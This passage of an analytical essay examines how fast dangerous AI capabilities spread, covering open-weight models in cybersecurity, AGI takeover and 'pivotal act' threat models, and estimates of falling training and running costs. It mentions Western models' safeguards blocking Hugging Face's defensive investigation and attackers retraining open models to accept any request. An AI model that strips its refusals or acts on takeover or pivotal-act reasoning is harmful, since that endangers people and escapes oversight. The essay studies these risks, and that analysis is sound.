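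The July attack on Hugging Face is the best example for this argument. According to the think tank CEPA, Hugging Face tried to investigate the intrusion with Western commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempts. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. Attacking and defending a network begin with the same steps, so a safeguard that blocks attackers may also block defenders. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that has stopped one such attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, and a single case from an AI company with its own experts and hardware is weak evidence of what a hospital could do.

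A developer could meet part of the need without publishing anything, by checking who the defenders are and giving them a version that doesn't refuse such work. But it would have to do this for far more defenders than Glasswing admitted, and in advance, because defenders responding to a break-in have little time to apply for access. Foreign governments also object that they could lose access. The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* argues that India shouldn't build its defences on a model it could lose because of American foreign policy. It cites work in which a coordinated group of open models found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. That is encouraging for defenders who lack Mythos, but attackers can download the same models.

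Saxe concedes that open weights help attackers too, and he describes how in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Until GLM-5.2 came out, he writes, hackers who used a leading model had to do so on a company's servers, which kept a record of their methods and targets. After its release, they could run a nearly equivalent model in private on eight processors and easily train it to agree to any request. Saxe thinks the risk of exposure had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. If so, the lack of a good open model gave defenders some extra time, which is what supporters of delay hope for.

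He nevertheless wants American laboratories to publish stronger models, because he doesn't think anyone can stop the spread. Stopping it would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. If American companies hold back, he expects much of the democratic world to run Chinese models instead, with permission to execute commands on its servers, and he considers this more dangerous than better-equipped hackers. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

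Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is closer to Toner than his defence of open models might suggest. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he calls it a "total blessing" that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones. He opposes a general ban on open models, which he thinks would only move the work to another country, and he finds it untenable to rely on one private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure. Strong open models let outsiders examine the danger, and organisations might adapt them to protect their own software. But he allows that hacking ability may be a point at which publishing a model becomes morally grey, and he would consider regulating that specific ability if open models kept up and the defensive work with Mythos proved weak. In October, after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws,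 he largely stood by his earlier optimism in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admitted to being nervous about it.

Much of this disagreement is only about open weights. Developers could delay open release and still give many more defenders monitored access to closed models, as Saxe wants. The value of a delay depends on what other developers do. If one laboratory waits 12 months before publishing a model and a competitor publishes an equivalent after six, the world gets six months of protection, and the first laboratory's users wait another six months for no benefit. A delay also achieves nothing if nobody uses the time to improve defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access could draw money and political attention away from repairing the infrastructure whose weaknesses make attacks so damaging.

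The argument that open models help defenders is weaker in biology because a better model doesn't readily yield a cure, which also limits the value of a leader's head start. Even a promising vaccine would need trials, factories and people willing to take it. Supporters of open release draw nearly all their examples from cybersecurity, so even if they are right about hacking, a delay could be worthwhile for models with dangerous biological skills.

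## The case that dangerous AI spreads in weeks, or before any defence exists

Toner, Saxe and Lambert disagree about how to use the time before a dangerous ability spreads, but they all expect defenders to have some. More pessimistic writers think that a great many people could have dangerous AI before any defence exists, or that the delay will be far too short for people to do what they must. Some of them expect a delay of a year or two, about as long as Toner does, but they expect a much greater danger and think ordinary precautions would fail against it.

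### Many builders and no safe AGI

Bergal fears in *AGI in a vulnerable world* that many people could build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one. Nobody would then have a trustworthy AGI to help with defence, and there would be too many potential builders to watch. She lists four conditions that would make this likely: AGI is hard to make safe; progress is limited by software; secrecy is poor; and the compute available to individuals grows quickly, while unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.

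These conditions are worse in combination. Suppose a safe design takes three years longer to develop than an unsafe one. If the unsafe design leaks a year after it is developed and needs only hardware that many people own, many people can build it for two years before a safe design exists. If it needs a $10 billion cluster, the leak alone does much less harm.

In 2020, Bergal extrapolated from the machine learning of the time. Large organisations made most of the advances, but small teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers were used to publishing, and a laboratory that became secretive might have found it harder to recruit. She offered this as an intuition and asked readers whether to take it seriously.

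Since then, the evidence on her conditions has been mixed. Leading laboratories disclose much less about their methods. Training a leading model also takes thousands of processors, so compute is more of a barrier than in her scenario. But several developers now give away finished models, which spares others the cost of training. The scenario would look much less likely if the best systems kept needing clusters that only a few organisations can afford, or if methods for making AGI safe were ready by the time AGI arrived.

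In one of Bergal's variants, safe AGI comes first but can't protect people. This could happen even if making AI safe is no harder than making it capable, as long as attack is easier than defence. Evidence that defenders with a better model reliably stop attackers with a slightly worse one would count against this variant.

Commenters on Bergal's essay question whether the world would ever reach a stage where many people can build AGI. One points out that a few organisations will be able to build it before many can, and that one of them probably will, after which things should quickly get much better or much worse. The commenter says this might not hold if powerful chips were already so common when someone found the method that many people could use it at once, or if a ban on AGI research succeeded only for a time. The second exception is a problem for MIRI's proposed halt. If chips and algorithms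 kept improving during the halt, many people might be able to build AGI as soon as it collapsed, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to cover both chips and algorithms in their draft agreement.

The number of builders it takes depends on how reckless they are. Another commenter guesses that about 1% of the actors able to build an unaligned AGI (one whose aims are not those its developers intended) would go ahead, perhaps because laws or an alarming accident had made the others cautious. On that guess, somebody builds one when about 100 actors are able to. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* actors goes ahead is

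1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 10% for 10 actors and 63% for 100. Someone else in the discussion thought 1% was far too low, having met two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom was prepared to "walk over bodies" to do it. Two people are hardly a sample, but the 1% is a guess too. With 10,000 potential builders, a figure of 0.01% would already give the same 63%.

A more hopeful reply is that, if progress is gradual and the best system is expensive to run, a hostile AGI would be opposed by many weaker systems that are together more powerful than it. When one AGI exists that costs $10 billion to deploy, there might also be 100 slightly weaker systems at $100 million each and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. The argument fails if extra copies of the best system cost little compared with developing it, because whoever controls it can then run a great many of them.

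### Why Yudkowsky thinks the leader must act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, published on MIRI's website, that GPUs are everywhere and researchers constantly improve and publish algorithms. He therefore expects that "2 years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world", five other actors will have it too. Elsewhere in the list he imagines rivals catching up after six months, a year or three years.

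In 2021 he had predicted that DeepMind would probably build AGI first and that another developer would follow about a year later, or sooner if someone stole the code. Within two years or so, Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies would have it. Even if the first three groups had the sense not to run their systems at full power, he expected a fourth to do it. He also warned laboratories to stop publishing before AGI was obviously close, because by then others would have nearly everything they needed and could finish the work in about three months.

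Yudkowsky is counting the time between the leading developer and its followers. The time between the first AGI and the first malicious one may be much shorter, because the leader's own system could be malicious. He expects any sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone unless its developers have aligned it.

Yudkowsky argues that a cautious leader who decides not to build anything dangerous leaves the problem to the next developer. As costs fall, weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI, and even an agreement among all the powerful ones only postpones the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stops completely everywhere. He adds that building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, because it won't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

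Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AGI to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one. MIRI's version of the list calls this a "pivotal use", though it is better known as a "pivotal act". His example is burning every GPU in the world. He doesn't advocate this, but thinks it only slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be. If developers aligned an AI that powerful badly, it would kill everyone, so they could not learn from the failure. He thinks people could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries, but that they have about two years and must get it right the first time.

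Toner also assumes a couple of years, but she is planning for criminals rather than an AI takeover. Two years might be enough to fix a lot of software and stockpile protective equipment, but Yudkowsky thinks these measures are useless against a much more intelligent opponent.

His conclusion therefore depends more on the claim that nothing short of a pivotal act would work than on the two years. It would count against him if several developers had AGIs able to cause a catastrophe and years passed without a catastrophe, or if ordinary defences contained a hostile AI that was clearly more capable than the people fighting it. Containing a weaker AI would be little evidence against him, because he expects some of the worst problems to appear only in more intelligent systems.

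### If a gaming computer is enough

Even two years is too long an estimate if AGI needs very little hardware. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects that it will need very little. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models, the text-trained systems that leading laboratories now build, will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different method that learns more like the brain. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning system. A small genome encodes it, yet with this one design people have invented farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors did not need on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

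He had estimated the hardware in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by counting the signals in a brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, this comes to

10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes considers even the upper figure generous, because a computer could run the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. That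 estimate allows about three years for people to make the method more efficient once it is widely known.

Other estimates were much higher. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3,600 of these cards. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the brain's efficiency, argued that training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs. Byrnes thought his own estimate was most likely to be wrong if researchers missed an important principle of the brain and made up for it with more computation. In June 2024 he raised his upper limit for the information an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to about 100, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. The new limit exceeds the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he did not change his odds.

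AGI would be easier to control if it required 1,000 GPUs rather than 1. A thousand GPUs is about a sixth of what Beam's developers used for pretraining. Many companies but few hobbyists could afford that many, and inspectors would have some chance of finding the cluster.

Byrnes suspects that training an AGI would also take little computation. A person's brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing up to be a competent 20-year-old engineer as it does in a year of engineering work. The writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested that the same ratio for language models may be several hundred million. By 2025, Byrnes was guessing that a single gaming card could train an AGI from scratch, though he expected researchers to use about ten data-centre processors and finish in a couple of weeks. A commenter under the 2025 essay estimated that a human lifetime's computation would cost roughly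 $200,000, and expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 in five years.

Controls on compute would then be almost useless. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end processors, but governments could hardly track every gaming PC, and by early 2023 gamers had most of the roughly 130,000 RTX 4090s that Nvidia had sold. A cap on training runs would have to be low enough to cover home computers. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once people know the method. He also sees little hope of regulating the researchers who might discover the method, since they work on small experimental models and post the results online. Even if training turns out to be expensive, he expects the weights to reach the dark web eventually, and many people could afford to retrain a finished model.

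There might be hardly any warning. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. Getting from one to the other might take 30 person-years of work or less, compared with the millions he attributes to the *AI 2027* scenario. The developers might still be testing the AI, so outsiders would have no product to notice. He also sees no good time to tell the public, because a great many people can use the method once it is known, but nobody outside can assess the danger or prepare for it while it stays secret. A careful group with a long lead could choose to go slowly, though he thinks this would gain months at best.

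On these assumptions, there is almost no time to prepare defences unless the work starts before anyone finds the method. Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away and wants researchers to use that time to work on alignment and ways to test such systems safely.

### Would such a discovery come as a surprise?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody should already have found a method this powerful if it existed. Byrnes concedes that extremely profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he offers counterexamples such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that such a breakthrough is possible, not that it is likely in a field where so many well-funded people are looking.

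Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that developers would have weaker versions of the new method before the complete one. They could combine these with language models and run them on enormous clusters, so progress would be smoother than Byrnes expects. Greenblatt thinks someone will automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He points out that chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. He estimates that even AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's.

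Byrnes answers that an incomplete version wouldn't impress anyone, because it would do nothing that language models can't already do. By the time it could do more, he says, most of the work would be finished. Another commenter compares this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, which may produce nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. That is possible, but evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which presumably had to be useful, which makes it more likely that partial versions would work.

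If Greenblatt is right, the large developers get there first and everyone else has to wait for costs to fall. That wait may be short if the method is new. A commenter on Bergal's essay thought that a task barely possible with massive compute could need far less within a year if the algorithm was new, because nobody would yet have tried the obvious ways to make it efficient. With a familiar algorithm, the commenter thought the same drop might take a couple of years.

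Another commenter on Byrnes's essay gives about a 3% chance to an extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading processors takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. The commenter treats the huge investment in AI as modest evidence against such a jump, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted that investment and those who expected a sudden jump had not.

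Byrnes's argument assumes that language models will stall before they become superintelligent, and that the new method will need little compute almost from the start. His test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found the company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. The "almost" AGI that One Useful Thing described in November 2026 had written an impressive plan. If language models pass the rest of the test and keep improving, his first assumption is wrong. A brain-like system that appeared in a weak form and improved over several years on large clusters would be evidence against a sudden jump, even if it eventually ran on a PC.

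### When every AGI obeys its owner

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky or Byrnes about solving the technical problem, but he explains why he still fears disaster in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and because obedience seems easier to build than concern for everybody's values. He also expects fairly gradual progress, so the first owner couldn't easily stop everyone else from building AGI. The owner would have to sabotage other projects by hacking them, then keep watch for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

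More and more people would then own AGIs, which would soon be able to improve themselves. Any owner could order one to hide, build factories underground or in space, and make itself more intelligent until it had a weapon that would win. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each player gains by striking. In a repeated game, players can punish a cheat in the next round, but here the first attack would probably win and leave no next round. Decent owners would hesitate to risk mass destruction, which would give the most ruthless owners the advantage.

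A commenter objected that two of these claims conflict. If the first attacker can defeat everybody, the first owner of an AGI could have stopped the others from building theirs. If stopping them is too hard, an attacker couldn't hold on to its victory. Herd replied that stopping the others (a "pivotal act") might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off until somebody worse acted first. This removes the contradiction but makes the argument depend on the first owners being reluctant to act.

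Herd came to doubt that they would be. After the discussion, he added that the danger seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and win over other governments by sharing the benefits of their AGI. AGI would then never spread to many owners, but the outcome would depend on the intentions and competence of the first few.

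He also accepted that the world might survive with a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. If each of five owners had an independent 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 5% in the first year and 40% over ten years. With 20 owners, the ten-year figure would be 87%. The 1% is invented, and owners who could deter one another might be far more careful. Herd acknowledges that nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war. However, those countries can usually tell who has attacked them and strike back.

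Herd's scenario therefore requires that an owner can prepare an attack in secret and that the victims can't retaliate. It would look less likely if inspectors could reliably detect hidden data centres and robot factories, or if an AGI's owner could protect enough of its forces to answer a surprise attack. Long-lasting agreements between rival owners would also make it look less likely, and Herd says he would welcome a workable way to achieve them.

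## How fast the cost of matching a capability falls

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely, but Toner doubts that controls on a given capability can last more than a couple of years. Unless someone publishes or steals the weights, how long the controls last depends on how soon a poorer actor can afford to train an equally capable model.

Suppose that the first developer spends *C* on training a model with a certain ability, and that the cost of training another model with the same ability falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C* ÷ *gᵗ*. A follower with a budget of *B* can afford it when

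*C* ÷ *gᵗ* = *B*

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

The earlier example of a smaller developer used the same rule, expressed as a halving time instead of a yearly factor. The table applies the rule to a model that cost $1 billion, using four values of *g* from published estimates.

| Yearly factor *g* | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
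| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

A faster rate shortens the wait less than proportionally. A *g* of 60 is 20 times as large as a *g* of 3, but it only cuts the wait to about a quarter. That difference still matters a lot to defenders, because four years is enough to replace a good deal of old software and one year probably isn't.

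The $1 billion is a round figure, and leading developers' budgets are growing. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing is rising fourfold a year. That money pays for far more than one training run. But if a single model did cost $10 billion, the follower with $10 million would wait 6.3 years at *g* = 3 and 1.7 years at *g* = 60.

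### Three estimates of the yearly fall

Cheaper chips and better methods both reduce the cost, so *g* is the product of two factors. Researchers have measured each factor separately for the image-sorting program whose training cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, so we can check their product against the actual fall. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for that level of accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. AI chips doubled the computation available per dollar about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. The product is 3.6 a year, close to the 3.8 a year calculated from the fall in training cost.

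For language models, the main estimates cover only the fall in training compute and leave out the savings from cheaper chips. If cheaper chips multiply *g* by 1.4, a *g* of 3 becomes 4.2, and the follower with $10 million waits 3.2 years instead of 4.2. If *g* is already 60, cheaper chips make almost no difference to the wait.

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author, Anson Ho, works at Epoch AI. Ho and his co-authors studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a known formula for a model's error in predicting text:

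*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants. The researchers represented progress by letting each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year. They treated a model from year *Y* as if it had *N* × e^(*r*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters, where *Y*₀ is a reference year and *r* is a rate estimated from the data. They adjusted *D* in the same way, with a separate rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed to reach a given error falls each year at roughly the sum of the two rates.

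They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Across their ten best-fitting versions of the formula, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The estimate is best read as a description of past progress, because it leaves out post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

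A later estimate needed a measure of ability that works across many years, because models soon score close to 100% on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

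where *k* is how much extra capability a developer gets from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, ln(training compute) can fall by Δ*b*/*k* without any loss of capability.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the factor would be 5 using the original Llama models alone, 4 using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They also left out distilled models, because part of the compute behind such a model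 went into the stronger one it learned from.

Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, thinks it is a mistake to leave these models out when estimating how fast others catch up, because followers will use whatever existing models they can get. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he used a simpler method. He picked a score on an index that averages ten tests, found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured the slope of a line through those models. He then repeated this for other scores.

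The slopes ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to about 30,000, with a median of 16. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted more was 57, which he rounded to 60. A single slope can be misleading. The 30,000 came from the 45-point level, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but the difference between the two models did not reflect a week's progress. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median looks more trustworthy.

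He also compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older, did better on tests, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 40 a year, though this estimate comes from only one pair of models.

### Which estimate suits a follower

These researchers measured different things. The factor of 3 describes past pretraining, and the factor of 6 describes how leading developers improved their own methods. Someone copying an existing capability can also learn from the models that already have it and from knowing that it is possible. Scher's method comes closest to measuring how fast the compute needed to copy a capability falls, but it relies on uncertain estimates of training compute. It looks for the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so a model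 whose compute has been underestimated can distort the trend. Early versions of his analysis gave a factor of 200, partly because of such errors.

A critic in the comments under Scher's post gave further reasons to think the method overstates catch-up. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests, or the models may have seen the questions during training. Newer models also do more computation while answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The critic still agreed that a yearly factor of 3 was too low. Scher predicted that matching a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later would take a twentieth of the original training compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Scher's 80% interval for the yearly factor was 2 to 200.

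Ho has since raised his estimate too. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence published by Epoch AI, his best guess was about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10, the follower waits two years with $10 million and one year with $100 million. With $10 million, the wait would be 6.6 years if the figure were 2 and 1.2 years if it were 50. The review gives Ho's own views rather than Epoch AI's. His guess includes post-training, for which there is very little public data, and he said it might change from day to day.

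Ho acknowledged weaknesses in the earlier work, including his own. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. A direct comparison is more reassuring. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on a test of general knowledge. Ho calculated a factor of 2 to 5 a year from the improvement among such models.

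A factor of 10 also seems hard to explain by algorithms alone. It would mean developers became a million times more efficient in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the difference. In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this on a small scale in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared the model designs and public text collections available in 2019 with later ones. On what they called a naive reading of the result, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If so, a poor developer can get much of the benefit, because some of the best collections are free to download, but this doesn't apply to the private data that leading laboratories buy or generate.

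### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often untrue. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and together they made training less than 10 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for the innovations they could not test brought the total gain to less than 100 times, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000 times over the same period.

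Most of the missing gain seems to come from large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient among their weaker models and 29 times among the stronger ones. When they extended the trend to a typical large training run of 2023, with about 10²² operations, the total gain from all innovations was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better chips.

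They conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. This helps a leader stay ahead, but it does less to stop others from matching an existing ability, because the saving depends on how much compute that ability took with the old method. Someone who copies a very large model therefore gets the large saving too. The next improvement of this kind saves less because it applies to a smaller run. If progress works this way, *g* shrinks over time, and the fall from $100 million to $10 million takes longer than the fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The waits in the table for the poorer follower would then be too short.

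The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Relative to LSTMs, the efficiency of a modern design that switches on only part of the network at a time appears to grow by 63% a year, simply because developers keep building larger models, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A follower has to beat the method the first developer used, so rapid progress against a 2012 design doesn't guarantee that the cost of catching up will fall. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress, which would make a treaty that caps training runs more effective than it looks.

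However, their evidence has a serious gap. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extrapolated their trends across about five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better data or post-training, so the real gains for small developers could be larger.

### The price of running a finished model

Running costs have also fallen. Epoch AI estimated how the price of reaching a given score changed on six tests over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year, and the fastest falls were so recent that they may not last.

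These prices are per token, and models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison was cheaper to train but more expensive to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models may stay expensive, since users pay for the reasoning every time. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports a reply from Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch that, on a very hard mathematics test, a newer model matched an older one's score of 27% eight months later with almost 90% fewer tokens. So the number of tokens per task can rise when developers introduce reasoning and then fall quickly as they refine it.

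*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, avoids this problem by counting what it costs to run a whole test. It found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among leading models. Prices can fall faster than costs, though, because a company can cut its profit when competitors appear. In line with this, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* shows prices falling much more slowly and evenly for openly licensed models than for the market as a whole. For open models alone, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, *The Price of Progress* found a factor of about 3 a year.

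That figure is most relevant to an attacker who runs an open model on his own machines, since he pays for processors and electricity rather than a company's list price. If hardware improvements cut his costs by a further factor of 1.4 a year, the total fall is about fourfold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure of 3 alongside the 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and a guess of 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is for running models and another is for pretraining them.

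Other methods give quite different answers. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* reports that the cost on one programming test halves every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, depending only on how the analyst fits a line to the same data. The slowest of these rates is a fall of about 30-fold a year, and the fastest is about 3,000-fold. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had fallen 600-fold since 2020, or a little under 3-fold a year. The price took 1.1 years to halve in the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years in the middle class. A slower fall is to be expected, because Du tracked market prices within each class rather than the price of a fixed ability.

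Scher thinks running costs matter little for most kinds of misuse. He cites a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 per success. His critic replied that today's models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and that running them on the hardest tasks they can manage costs enough to matter.

### How soon a gaming card is enough

People who run models at home are also limited by their hardware. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming card, which cost less than $2,500, took 6 to 12 months to match the best model in the world. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. The following July, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74% and was small enough to run on such a card.

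According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch's data, the lag was six or seven months on three of the four measures and 12 months on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The longer lag on LMArena fits that explanation.

The consumer lag of six to 12 months is shorter than any wait in the table for a follower with $10 million, because the owner of a gaming card does not have to train anything. A company such as LG has already paid for the training and published the model. The lag is therefore weak evidence of how soon an actor with little money could train a model, and it would grow if companies stopped publishing small models.

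GLM-5.2, the open model that alarmed Saxe, needs eight processors. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that in about 18 months, by late 2027, a single gaming card would run a new, more efficient model of similar ability. He called this conservative. GLM-5.2 itself would not fit on one card. This is one practitioner's forecast, but 18 months is longer than the lag Epoch measured, so the forecast does not require progress to speed up.

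### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the date when a follower can pay for one successful training run, but few developers succeed at the first attempt. If experiments and failed runs make the whole project cost three times as much as the final run, the wait grows by ln(3) ÷ ln(*g*) years, which is one year at *g* = 3 and about six months at *g* = 10. Followers may need fewer attempts than the leader did, because they know what is possible and can often read how others did it.

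Later training stages are a bigger problem for the estimates. In most cases Scher counted only pretraining, assuming that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute. That may have been true of most models up to 2025, but Beam's developers used more than twice as much processor time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Post-training can also save compute. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. Nobody knows how fast the cost of these stages is falling, because developers publish little about them.

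Data and staff don't get cheaper as fast as computation, if they get cheaper at all. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppose our follower with $10 million has to spend $8 million on data and salaries. That leaves $2 million for computing, and at *g* = 10 he waits 2.7 years instead of two. If data and salaries cost $10 million, he can never match the capability, however cheap computation becomes.

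Pilz and colleagues warn that a large training run is also difficult to engineer, and that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. A company with $10 million can advertise for people who know how to train one, but a terrorist group might find hiring them harder than raising the money.

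## Who holds the compute and how much a hostile actor needs

However cheap training becomes, a developer still needs someone to sell or rent it the chips. A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced ones. This concentration is a serious obstacle for a hostile group that wants to train a leading model, but a much smaller one for a group that only wants to run a model it has downloaded.

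### The biggest owners

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 processor. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

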